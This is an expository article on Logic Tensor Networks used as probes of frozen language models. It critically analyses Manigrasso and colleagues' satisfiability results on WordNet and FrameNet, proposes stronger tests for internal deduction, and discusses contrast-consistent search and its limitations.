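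The value of *p* sets how strict the statement is. With *p* = 1, the result is the plain mean. With *p* = 5, it falls to about 0.44 in this example, and as *p* grows further it approaches the lowest value, 0.3. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez usually train with *p* = 2, so that training doesn't focus too much on outliers, but use *p* = 5 to check whether a general statement holds in a trained network. Manigrasso and colleagues set *p* to 2 in all their experiments.

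A satisfiability score is therefore not a percentage of correct answers. With *p* = 2, a formula that is completely true of 90% of the sentences and completely false of the other 10% scores 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68.

Vacuous satisfaction can also inflate the score of a rule with an "if" part. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez give an example with three objects, one of which doesn't meet the condition. The implication has an average truth value of 0.83 over all three objects, but 0.75 over the two that meet the condition. Real Logic has a "guarded" form of "for all" that leaves out objects that don't meet the condition.

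### Learning as satisfaction

Training a Logic Tensor Network means searching for the parameters that make the whole knowledge base as true as possible:

θ* = argmax over θ of SatAgg { *G*_θ(φ) : φ in *K* }

Here *K* is the set of formulas, *G*_θ(φ) is the truth value of formula φ when the parameters are θ, and SatAgg combines the truth values of all the formulas into one, usually with the same function used for "for all". Gradient descent minimises the loss, 1 − SatAgg.

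Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024), in *LTNtorch*, describe the software library that Manigrasso and colleagues used, and they illustrate it with a network that tells dogs from cats. The knowledge base has two formulas:

∀dog Dog(dog)

∀cat ¬Dog(cat)

Suppose a batch contains two dogs, which the network rates 0.9 and 0.6, and two cats, which it rates 0.2 and 0.4. The first formula has errors of 0.1 and 0.4, so its truth value is about 0.71. In the second, "not" turns the cats' ratings into 0.8 and 0.6, so its truth value is about 0.68. Combining the two with *p* = 2 gives a satisfaction of about 0.70 and a loss of 0.30. The software then works backwards through this arithmetic to find how the loss depends on each rating, and then on each of the network's weights.

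With a cut-off of 0.5, the network already classifies all four animals correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Satisfaction is only 0.70, however, and training will keep pushing the ratings towards 1 and 0.

With more than two classes, it's easier to use one predicate that takes an example and a label, as in isOfClass(Gordon, GermanShepherd). But given three sentences and their three labels, an ordinary "for all" would cover all nine combinations, and so would require Gordon to be a German Shepherd, a cheetah and a saiga at once. Diagonal quantification, written ∀Diag(x, y), pairs each sentence only with its own label. It is called diagonal because these pairs form the diagonal of a grid of all nine combinations.

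Diagonal quantification also greatly reduces computation. The simplest formula that Manigrasso and colleagues tested has seven variables. With 128 entries for each variable, ordinary quantification would have to evaluate more than 500 trillion combinations, while diagonal quantification evaluates only 128.

### Why some operators train badly

Two operators can be equally acceptable as logic but behave very differently in training. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares operators by the gradient each passes back to its inputs, since training can't improve an input that receives no gradient.

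The minimum passes a gradient only to its lowest input. For example, suppose the rule that all ravens are black is applied to a dataset in which someone has thrown red paint over one raven. If the network correctly classifies that bird as a red raven, the minimum applies the whole correction to that correct observation and ignores every other bird. Gradient descent can also get stuck when it uses the minimum. With Gödel operators, it reached a fully true solution to the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" from only 88.8% of random starting points.

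The Łukasiewicz "and" has the opposite weakness. It gives all its inputs the same gradient when its result is above 0, but no gradient when its result is 0. With *n* inputs chosen at random, the chance of a nonzero gradient is 1 in *n* factorial, which is 1 in 120 for five inputs and 1 in 362,880 for nine.

Multiplication almost always passes a gradient to every input, but the size can be wrong. The gradient for *a* in *ab* is *b*. If both are 0.1, the conjunction needs a large correction, but each input gets a gradient of only 0.1. In a conjunction of nine atoms at 0.5, each atom gets a gradient of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004.

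Taking logarithms solves this, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the gradient for *a* becomes 1/*a* whatever the other inputs are. In *logLTN*, Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) built a version of Logic Tensor Networks that works entirely with logarithms, and it outperformed earlier sets of operators on a clustering task and an arithmetic task. But some formulas must first be rewritten so that "not" applies only to atoms. Under the operators they start from, this rewriting can lower a formula's truth value but can't raise it.

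A smaller problem is that the gradient of the measure used for "for all" can become unstable as all the truth values approach 1, because the calculation then divides by a number close to 0. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez avoid this by moving the truth values slightly away from 1 before combining them.

### Logic as a training loss, and what freezing changes

A Logic Tensor Network normally uses these gradients to update the networks underneath. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a picture with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The vision network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the first object being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of it, but only 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest.

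With the product operators, the rule has a truth value of about 0.61. Raising the network's confidence that the second object is a cushion would increase this value fastest, with a gradient of 0.77, compared with 0.43 for "armrest". Training therefore pushes the network towards "cushion", although nobody has labelled the object. Lowering the network's confidence that the first object is a chair would also make the rule truer, with a gradient of 0.43, so training pushes in that direction too.

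A network trained this way can learn to recognise digits without seeing a label for any of them. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez trained one on pairs of handwritten digits, giving it only the sum of each pair. The formula stated that the images show some pair of digits that adds up to the given sum. After training on 3,000 examples, the network got 93.5% of new sums right, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary network trained to predict the sum directly. With two-digit numbers and only 1,500 examples, the first network got 88.2% right and the ordinary one 2.1%. Training got stuck in about one run in five, so these figures are averages over the best ten of fifteen runs.

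The vectors can be trainable too. In a later version of the example about smokers and their friends, each of the fourteen people is a vector of five numbers that starts out random. Training adjusts the vectors using both the facts and the rules in the knowledge base, which records who has cancer in the first group only but includes the rule that smokers have cancer. After training, the network rated the smokers in the second group as having cancer too. It also slightly altered some of the given facts about two people in the first group, because those facts contradicted the rules.

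Manigrasso earlier worked on an object detector in which the image network and the Logic Tensor Network were trained together. The Logic Tensor Probe takes its vectors from a frozen language model, so training can change only how the probe selects and classifies information from them.

### Querying and logical consequence

A trained Logic Tensor Network can calculate the truth value of a formula that wasn't in the knowledge base. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez call this a query and distinguish it from checking whether the formula is a logical consequence of the knowledge base, which is a much stronger claim.

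A query concerns only the parameter setting that training happened to reach, while logical consequence concerns all possible settings. For a threshold *q* between 0.5 and 1, a formula is a consequence of the knowledge base if every setting that satisfies the knowledge base to at least *q* also gives the formula a truth value of at least *q*.

After training, a statement can have a truth value of 1 even if it doesn't follow from the knowledge base. In an example from Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, the knowledge base contains only "A or B". A doesn't follow from this, because B could be true and A false. But suppose the truth values of A and B are themselves the parameters, and both start at 0. The gradient for each is 1 minus the other's value, so they rise together until both reach 1. This happened in all ten of their training runs. Anyone who then queried A would get a truth value of 1 and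 might wrongly conclude that A follows from "A or B".

A better method is to search for a counterexample. Training now minimizes the truth value of A, with a heavy penalty if the truth value of "A or B" falls below 0.95. It quickly reaches a counterexample, with A at 0 and B at 1. When such a search finds no counterexample, the researchers treat the formula as a consequence, although gradient descent can miss counterexamples.

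The test formulas of a Logic Tensor Probe are what Serafini and d'Avila Garcez call generalization truth queries, which apply a trained predicate to examples it hasn't seen. Manigrasso and colleagues trained their probes from several random starting points and averaged the scores, which shows how much the results vary with the starting point. But agreement between runs doesn't establish logical consequence, as the example with A and B shows.

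One could also search for counterexamples here by training a probe to satisfy the training formulas while making a test formula as false as possible on the same hidden states. If this succeeded, the original probe's high score would depend on which of several equally good solutions training had found. Manigrasso and colleagues did not try this search.

Real Logic derives a conjunction from its parts by combining their truth values, for example by multiplying them. This happens after the probe has read the hidden states, so it provides no evidence that the language model performs a similar step internally.

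### Assembling the probe

The Logic Tensor Probe puts these pieces on top of a language model in seven steps.

1. The language model processes an English sentence. Its weights are frozen.
2. Software collects the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. This step has no parameters.
3. Two linear transformations turn each hidden state into a key and a value, which are both vectors. These transformations are trained.
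4. Three query vectors, one each for the subject, the action and the object, pick out the relevant tokens by comparing themselves with the keys. The query vectors start out random and are trained.
5. Small neural networks, one for each predicate, take the resulting vectors and return truth values. These networks are trained.
6. Real Logic combines the truth values into one for the whole formula. This is fixed arithmetic.
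7. The loss measures how far the result is from 1. The gradient runs back through steps 6, 5, 4 and 3, and stops at the hidden states.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because logic and language models divide a sentence differently. A predicate such as isOfClass takes an object as its argument, while the model produces a vector for each token, and "German Shepherd" is at least two tokens. For many earlier probes, a researcher had to mark which tokens were the subject and which were the object. Manigrasso and colleagues' probe learns this using the same kind of attention that language models use.

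For each token, the probe multiplies the query and the key number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the subject query gives "Gordon" a score of 3, "Shepherd" a score of 1 and the other three tokens in "Gordon is a German Shepherd" a score of 0. The weights are then 0.78 for "Gordon", about 0.1 for "Shepherd" and 0.04 for each of the others. The subject vector is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

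The "subject" query is named for its purpose and isn't constrained to attend to the grammatical subject. It will learn to attend to whichever tokens contain useful information. In OpenLLaMA, that could be a later token that contains information about Gordon from earlier in the sentence.

In step 5, each network ends in a softmax, a function that makes the outputs for all labels add up to 1. Each label is a list of zeros with a single 1 that selects the output for that label. The truth value of isOfClass(obj, GermanShepherd) is therefore the share the network gives to German Shepherds among 753 animal classes. Because the shares add up to 1, the knowledge base doesn't need a formula to rule out an animal being both a cheetah and a saiga.

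Because of the softmax, the same truth value can also reflect very different performance depending on the number of classes. A network that spreads its output evenly gives each of the eight macroclasses a truth value of 0.125, but each of the 753 classes only about 0.001.

Manigrasso and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer they examined. For the animal sentences, they used batches of 128 and went through the data 100 times, or about 4,700 updates of the probe's parameters. They don't give the length of the keys and values. If these are as long as OpenLLaMA's hidden states, the two transformations in step 3 have about 33.6 million coefficients in total, all learned from 6,014 statements.

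### Formulas for training and testing

The sentences come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Seven formulas define what the probe learns from them:

- φ1: the subject has the given name, such as Gordon.
- φ2: the verb expresses the given action, such as "is a".
- φ3: the object belongs to the given class, such as German Shepherd.
- φ4: the object belongs to the given macroclass, such as carnivore.
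- φ5: the object is the given habitat, such as a domestic environment.
- φ6: the vector extracted for the subject has the label "subject".
- φ7: the vector extracted for the object has the label "object".

Different sentences suit different formulas. "Gordon is a German Shepherd" provides an example for φ3, "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" for φ4, and "German Shepherd lives in a Domestic Environment" for φ5.

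Each of the seven consists of "for all" and a single atomic formula. For example, φ4 is

∀Diag(obj, q) isOfMacroclass(obj, q)

where q is the correct macroclass for each object. None of them contains "and", "or", "not" or "implies". In particular, the knowledge base has no rule that German Shepherds are carnivores, only an English sentence to that effect, from which the probe learns to connect the object with the label "carnivore". During training, then, the Logic Tensor Probe is a set of ordinary classifiers that share an attention mechanism and have an unusual loss. The problems with gradients through "and" don't arise, because there is no "and" to pass through.

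Half of the training statements are negative examples, made by swapping subject and object, as in "German Shepherd is a Gordon". Manigrasso and colleagues say isSubject and isObject are meant to detect whether the parts of a sentence are in the right order, which suggests that the negative examples mainly affect φ6 and φ7. They don't explain how false sentences are used in the formulas, which all begin with "for all" and contain no "not".

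The connectives appear only in the three formulas kept for testing.

| Formula | Example sentence | What the formula joins with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| φ8 | Gordon is a German Shepherd | Five atoms: name, subject label, action, class, object label |
| φ9 | Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is carnivorous | The five atoms of φ8, plus name, subject label, macroclass and object label for the second half |
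| φ10 | Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon lives in a domestic environment | The five atoms of φ8, plus name, subject label, habitat and object label for the second half |

(The paper's diagram of the probe shows a loss attached to φ10, but the text and the results make clear that φ8, φ9 and φ10 played no part in training.)

To score φ9, the probe extracts two subjects and two objects in a single pass. The first object is "German Shepherd" and the second is "carnivorous". Because "carnivorous" appears in the sentence, a probe can find the atom about Gordon's diet true by recognising the word, without any inference from his breed. The same is true of "domestic environment" in φ10. A more direct test of inference would pair the macroclass formula with a sentence that names only the breed.

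Manigrasso and colleagues also don't explain how the probe distinguishes the two halves. Their example training sentences each have one subject and one object, so it is unclear how queries learned from such sentences separate a first "Gordon" from a second.

The scores for these formulas also depend on how the probe calculates "and". The paper's appendix gives the operators for "not", "implies" and "for all", but none for "and". As it happens, none of the ten WordNet formulas uses "not" or "implies", and "and" is the only connective that any of them does use. (A second experiment, on a database called FrameNet, does test implications.)

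Multiplication is the most likely choice, because the operator given for "implies" belongs to the same family, and Serafini and d'Avila Garcez recommend the whole set. This choice is still an assumption, since the software library also offers the Gödel and Łukasiewicz operators. The table shows one sentence's truth value under each version if every atom had a truth value of 0.9.

| How "and" is calculated | φ8 (five atoms) | φ9 or φ10 (nine atoms) |
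|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Gödel (minimum) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the probe multiplies truth values, φ9 can score well below φ8 just because it is longer, even if the probe reads every part of both equally well. If it takes the minimum, length has no such effect, and a lower score for φ9 would mean that at least one of its four extra atoms was harder to read. With either operator, a conjunction can't score higher than its lowest-scoring atom, so a predicate that the probe reads poorly limits the score of every test formula that contains it.

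## What the Logic Tensor Probe experiments found

Manigrasso and colleagues ran two experiments, one on simple statements about animals and one on annotated English sentences. In both, the probe read basic facts from the hidden states much better than the baselines did. The compound formulas they used to look for deduction provide weaker evidence, because the scores for "and" formulas mostly follow from the scores for their parts, and "if" formulas score highly even when the probe has learned nothing about the sentences.

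### Models, sentences and baselines

The frozen models were BERT-large (2018), which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and the four-bit version of OpenLLaMA-7b (2023). *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to read and alter hidden states, describes the Logic Tensor Probe but reports no new experiment with it, and nobody appears to have published one since. Researchers have used other probes to look for logic in newer models. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B can distinguish valid short arguments from invalid ones, and that this becomes easier across the middle layers.

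Manigrasso and colleagues trained separate probes at different depths and did five runs at each depth from different random starting weights. The best layers they report and the layers marked on their plots are all multiples of four, so they may have tested only every fourth layer.

The animal experiment uses 6,014 training statements, covering 271 names, 753 classes, 28 habitats and 8 macroclasses. The classes and macroclasses come from two levels of WordNet's hierarchy, which places each term under a broader one. The names and classes in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, because the probe can only recognise labels it has already learned.

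The other experiment uses FrameNet, a database in which human annotators have marked the kind of situation each sentence describes. In "John lives in Amsterdam", the situation, or frame, is Residence, and its frame elements are the Resident (John) and the Location (Amsterdam). For these sentences, the probe extracts one vector for each possible frame element instead of one each for the subject, action and object.

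FrameNet also records how frames relate to each other. One frame can be a more specific version of another, as Temporary_stay is of Residence. A frame can presuppose another, be part of it, or describe it from one participant's point of view. Manigrasso and colleagues followed chains of these relations to find frames that a reader could infer from others, even if no word in the sentence mentions them. They call the inferred frames implicit and the frames that imply them explicit.

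The researchers aimed to keep only implicit frames that follow from between five and ten explicit frames, each with at least 100 annotated sentences. With fewer than five, the probe might learn some other property that the explicit frames share. With more than ten, the implicit frame might be so general that almost any sentence would imply it. This left 20 implicit frames and 126 implications, such as "a hostile encounter implies emotions" and "a building implies existence". Some of these are loose associations, so a model could reason well and still not satisfy them all.

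For comparison, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, so that "Gordon is a German Shepherd" might have the label "saiga". For OpenLLaMA, they also report results for probes trained on random numbers instead of hidden states. Both kinds of probe can learn which labels are common, but not which label belongs to which sentence.

### The scores

The table gives the average satisfiability score at the best layer. For the animal formulas, that was layer 8 in BERT and layer 24 in OpenLLaMA. For the FrameNet implications, it was layer 12, except that OpenLLaMA did best at layer 8 on implications from explicit to implicit frames.

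| Formula | BERT | BERT, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA | OpenLLaMA, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Action | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Class | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Macroclass | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Habitat | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| φ8: name, action and class | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
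| φ9: φ8 plus name and macroclass | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| φ10: φ8 plus name and habitat | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frame element → its frame | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Explicit frame → implicit frame | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The scores for single predicates are the clearest result. The probe learned to find the name and animal tokens without labels marking those tokens, and it picked the right name out of 271 almost every time. Class was the hardest predicate, probably because there are 753 classes. In OpenLLaMA, the class score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

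The score for actions means less than it seems to, because the probe on random features already reached 0.82. The training sentences use very few verbs, and some may be much more common than others. A probe that always guessed the same verb would score about 0.82 if that verb were right for 97% of the sentences.

The formulas φ8, φ9 and φ10 each include a name and a class. The baseline probes scored 0.00 on both, so they had to score 0.00 on these conjunctions as well. The 0.00 baselines make the scores of up to 0.74 look impressive, but they add no information beyond the baselines for single predicates.

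### What the conjunctions add

The probe never trained on a formula linking Gordon to a macroclass. Manigrasso and colleagues therefore argue that if it rates "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is carnivorous" as true, the link must come from information in the hidden states. They conclude that the score results from the logical consistency of the probe's predictions and, by extension, of the model's internal representations.

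If the probe read each part separately, we could estimate its scores for φ8, φ9 and φ10 by multiplying the scores for their parts. For OpenLLaMA, the scores for name, action and class multiply to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.79, or about 0.77, close to the 0.74 reported for φ8. The middle column of the next table repeats this calculation for the other formulas.

| Formula | Reported score | Product of the parts' scores | Estimate allowing for *p* = 2 |
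|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, φ8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| BERT, φ9 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BERT, φ10 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ8 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ9 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The product works well for OpenLLaMA but is too low for φ9 and φ10 in BERT. Some mismatch is expected, because a product of averages only approximates the average of a product. Suppose the probe gets both class and habitat perfectly right in half the sentences and completely wrong in the other half. Each has an average truth value of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the conjunction is true in half the sentences. Errors may well coincide like this in φ9 and φ10, where the same name appears twice.

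Satisfiability scores aren't plain averages either, because the "for all" operator with *p* = 2 gives extra weight to large errors. The last column accounts for this, assuming that the probe's truth values are all close to 0 or 1 and that errors in different parts are independent. Under these assumptions, BERT's score of 0.67 for class corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, since 1 − √0.11 is about 0.67, and its score of 0.74 for habitat corresponds to about 7%. With the small error rates for names and actions included, about 17% of the φ10 sentences would have at least one wrong part. This would give a score of 1 − √0.17, or about 0.59, which is close to the reported 0.58.

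For BERT, all three estimates are within about 0.01 of the reported scores. For OpenLLaMA, they are 0.05 or 0.06 too high, but the large variation in its class score could easily explain the difference. The formulas also include isSubject and isObject, whose scores Manigrasso and colleagues don't report, and errors in those would lower the conjunctions' scores further. The conjunctions score no better in either model than expected from reading their parts separately.

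Even the macroclass in φ9, the most obvious candidate for an inference, doesn't require one, because the probe can get it right just by recognising the word "carnivorous" in the test sentence. If the probe used "Shepherd" instead, it could still have learned the link to "carnivore" from the training sentence "German Shepherd is a Carnivore".

The negative examples only reverse the word order, so they don't help to separate recognition from inference. None is a grammatical but false claim such as "German Shepherd lives in Grassland", and all the example test sentences are true. When tested on grassland, a probe that only recognises words would probably give "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon lives in grassland" a high truth value, while one that relied on what the model had inferred about Gordon ought to give it a low one. Scores for such sentences would show which kind of probe Manigrasso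 and colleagues had trained.

### Why the implications score so high

In the FrameNet experiment, Manigrasso and colleagues trained the probe to recognise frames and then tested whether its predictions satisfied implications it hadn't been trained on. For example, if the probe classifies a sentence as describing a hostile encounter, it should also classify it as involving emotions. The probe scored 0.96 to 0.98 on these implications, the highest for any compound formula in either experiment, but the baselines scored 0.89 to 0.97.

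Part of the explanation is that random guessing already scores 0.75 on any implication, as the researchers point out. "If A then B" is false in only one of the four possible cases. In Real Logic, where the truth value of an implication is 1 − *a* + *ab*, a probe that gives every frame a truth value of 0.5 scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The trained baselines are higher still, probably because most frames are absent from most sentences, which a probe can learn even from shuffled labels. If it gives every explicit frame a truth value of 0.1 and every implicit frame 0.3, each implication has a truth value of 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The probe has learned nothing about individual sentences, but it satisfies the rules vacuously because it gives the "if" part a low truth value.

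The three-object example from Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez, Serafini and Spranger, in which the implication averaged 0.833 instead of 0.75, shows how this happens. The "then" part has truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The object with 0.2 doesn't meet the condition, so the implication has a value of 1 for that object, and the lowest of the three values becomes the highest.

When a rule's condition is rare, the effect can hide complete failure. Suppose only one sentence in 100 contains an explicit frame, and the probe recognises it but misses the implicit frame that should follow. The probe has failed the only sentence that tests the rule, but the other 99 satisfy the rule vacuously. With *p* = 2, the score is therefore 1 − √0.01 = 0.90, which equals the shuffled baseline for BERT.

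*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes a similar case with the rule that all ravens are black. One observer sees a thousand black ravens and one white raven. Another sees a thousand objects that are neither black nor ravens, and one white raven. The rule has the same truth value for both observers, although the second has never seen a black raven. With the probe's version of "for all", that truth value would be about 0.97.

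The important result is therefore the gap between the probe's score and its baselines, which Manigrasso and colleagues call modest but significant. For implications from explicit to implicit frames, the probe scored 0.96 on OpenLLaMA's hidden states and 0.94 on random numbers. For implications from elements to frames, the gap was also 0.02. Some of that gap may reflect real knowledge of the rules, but it could also reflect a change in how often the probe asserts the "if" part, and a satisfiability score doesn't distinguish between the two.

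BERT's results give another reason for caution. Its probes predicted frames best at layer 8 but were most consistent with the explicit-to-implicit rules at layer 12. The layer 12 probe could have been more consistent because it missed more explicit frames, since a rule is vacuously true when the probe misses its explicit frame.

The guarded form of "for all", which leaves out cases where the condition is false, would remove the problem. Manigrasso and colleagues don't report guarded scores for the implications, but they report F1 for the frames. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the sentences that have a frame and rarely predicts the frame where it's absent, so vacuous satisfaction can't raise it. For implicit frames, F1 was 0.82 in BERT and 0.80 in OpenLLaMA, compared with baselines between 0.34 and 0.42. These F1 scores are better evidence that a probe can predict implicit frames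 from the hidden states than the implication scores are.

### What the layers show

Manigrasso and colleagues expected a model that reasons deductively to satisfy different statements best at different depths. For example, they expected satisfaction of "Gordon is a German Shepherd" to peak in a deeper layer than "Gordon is a dog". This order is a little surprising, because a model that deduces "dog" from "German Shepherd" would need the breed first. They don't explain the order, but a model might instead identify an animal's broad category before its exact breed.

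On FrameNet, F1 peaked at layer 8 for both explicit and implicit frames in both models. Manigrasso and colleagues take this as a sign that, on average, the models don't infer implicit frames from explicit ones. They suggest that the models identify both at the same time.

The animal results show no difference either. Class and macroclass both peak at layer 8 in BERT and layer 24 in OpenLLaMA, as do names and actions, which need no inference. Manigrasso and colleagues suggest that deeper layers are generally better at complex predicates, citing φ8, φ9 and φ10 at layer 24 of OpenLLaMA. But the simplest predicates also did best at that layer, so its advantage seems to have little to do with complexity. BERT scored best early, and its scores for these formulas were much lower in the last layer.

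The best layer also varies with the kind of question within a single model. OpenLLaMA did best at layer 24 on animals but at layer 8 on frames. Manigrasso and colleagues think the way each dataset divides up meaning may influence this, since WordNet uses specific categories and FrameNet uses broad situations. If so, the best layer depends partly on the labels and doesn't show where the model reasons in general.

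The FrameNet result counts against the prediction, but it isn't strong evidence that the models don't reason in steps, because the probe could be making the inference itself. For example, the implicit frame Boundary follows from exactly five explicit frames, which cover buildings, roads, natural features and two kinds of place. Bounded_entity and Being_located follow from the same five. A probe that can recognise these five frames can learn during training to report Boundary whenever one of them is present. Explicit and implicit frames would then peak together whether or not the language model reasons in steps, because the probe uses the same information for both.

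A curve can also start rising several layers before it peaks, so two curves can both peak at layer 8 even if one starts rising at layer 2 and the other at layer 6. If the researchers tested only every fourth layer, they could have missed a gap of two or three layers.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a more direct search for intermediate steps, in transformers trained on logic problems. A solver first works out which statements in each problem are provable. A linear probe that needs no training then tests whether the hidden states of every token contain this information. On problems within the range covered in training, the provability of intermediate steps became easier to read as the number of layers increased, as one would expect from forward chaining, in which a reasoner starts with the given facts and applies rules repeatedly to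 obtain new ones. Because the probe is not trained, it can't have learned the links between facts and conclusions from labelled examples, whereas the Logic Tensor Probe could have.

Manigrasso and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and describe the deductions as possible in principle from the hidden states. In a footnote, they warn that a successful probe isn't always proof of reasoning, but add that careful use of the probe could rule out alternatives such as a recalled association. But elsewhere they say the method can determine when a model deduces something that a sentence only implies, and the animal sentences are too explicit to support this.

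### A stronger test

A better version of the animal experiment would give the model a sentence that names the breed but not the macroclass. It would also keep the probe from learning the connection during its own training. Both changes are possible with the existing data:

1. Set aside about 150 of the 753 classes, including German Shepherd, and remove every training example that connects them with a macroclass.
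2. Train the macroclass predicate on the remaining classes, using sentences that name only the class. The label for "Kobe is a cheetah" would be "carnivore", although that word isn't in the sentence.
3. Run "Gordon is a German Shepherd" through the frozen model and query isOfMacroclass(obj, Carnivore).
4. Compare the truth value with those of the seven wrong macroclasses, and repeat the test at every layer.

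In this test, recognising the word "carnivore" doesn't help the probe, and none of its training examples give the macroclass of German Shepherds. If it still answered correctly for most of the classes it hadn't trained on, the hidden states would have to represent German Shepherds similarly to other carnivores. The connection between breed and macroclass would then come at least partly from the language model.

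How much this proves would depend on which animals remain in the training set. If the probe has trained on poodles and beagles, a German Shepherd's similarity to them is enough for it to succeed. Leaving out all dogs would make the test harder, because the nearest remaining examples might be wolves or cats. The difference in results between the two tests would show how much the probe relies on close relatives.

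Layer 0 is again a useful comparison because each vector there depends only on its own token. An improvement at higher layers would show that processing the sentence makes the macroclass easier to read, though some of the improvement could come from combining "German" with "Shepherd", which on its own usually means a person who looks after sheep.

Even a clear success would leave open whether the model deduced Gordon's macroclass or recalled that German Shepherds are carnivores. Invented animals would help, because the model can't have stored facts about them. A text could read: "Blickets are carnivores. Wugs are herbivores. Gordon is a blicket." In half the examples, Gordon would be a wug instead. Every text mentions both diets, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one of them and has to identify which one applies to Gordon. There is some reason to think that newer models could handle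 such texts. *Logical subspace in LLMs* identifies a small part of the hidden states in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B that is enough to preserve performance on arguments with English words. The effects of keeping or removing this part carry over to arguments with made-up words.

The invented animals would also allow a better test of the order of steps. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with two linear probes at each layer of a frozen model. A "fact probe" reads the hidden state at an entity's token to test whether the model has retrieved a fact about it. An "answer probe" reads the last token of the question to test whether the model has the final answer. In the Gordon example, one probe could test for the diet of blickets at the word "blicket" in the last sentence, and another could test for Gordon's diet at the end of the text. If the diet of blickets consistently became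 readable a few layers before Gordon's did, that would be the kind of trace Manigrasso and colleagues were looking for. The probes would have to cover every layer, because a single attention step can carry information between tokens within one layer.

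## Other ways to tie logic to a frozen model

The Logic Tensor Probe learns its predicates from labels, so someone has to record that German Shepherds are carnivores before the probe can learn to detect it. Labeling is impossible for questions nobody can answer and risky for questions people often get wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces the labels with a law of logic.

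### Logic in place of labels

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The frozen model processes both texts. A linear probe, trained without labels for which text is true, then maps the hidden state of each text's last token to a probability that the text is true.

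The easiest difference for a probe to find is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train the probe to minimise a loss with two terms. For one pair, with probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", it is

loss = ( *p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻) )² + min( *p*⁺, *p*⁻ )²

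The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which is also the rule for "not" in Real Logic. But it is also zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents that by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes the probe to give one of the texts a low probability. The second term wouldn't work alone, because a probe could then give both texts a low probability.

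Suppose the probe assigns 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, for a loss of 0.10. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25, and assigning 0 to both would give a loss of 1. Only 1 and 0, in either order, give a loss of zero.

A probe that gives "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.8 also has a loss of 0.10, so training can sort the questions into two groups but can't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that scored higher on the test questions, which uses the correct answers for that one choice. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "yes" group without labels, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised. Conjunctions can help because "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the group that gains members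 when statements are joined should be the false one.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. They left a sixth model out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model's hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the hidden states still contained the information needed for a correct answer when the model answered wrongly.

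### What else satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to be as consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss alone doesn't justify this expectation. If a probe gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd, its loss is exactly zero, although its answers have nothing to do with cats or mammals. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the question.

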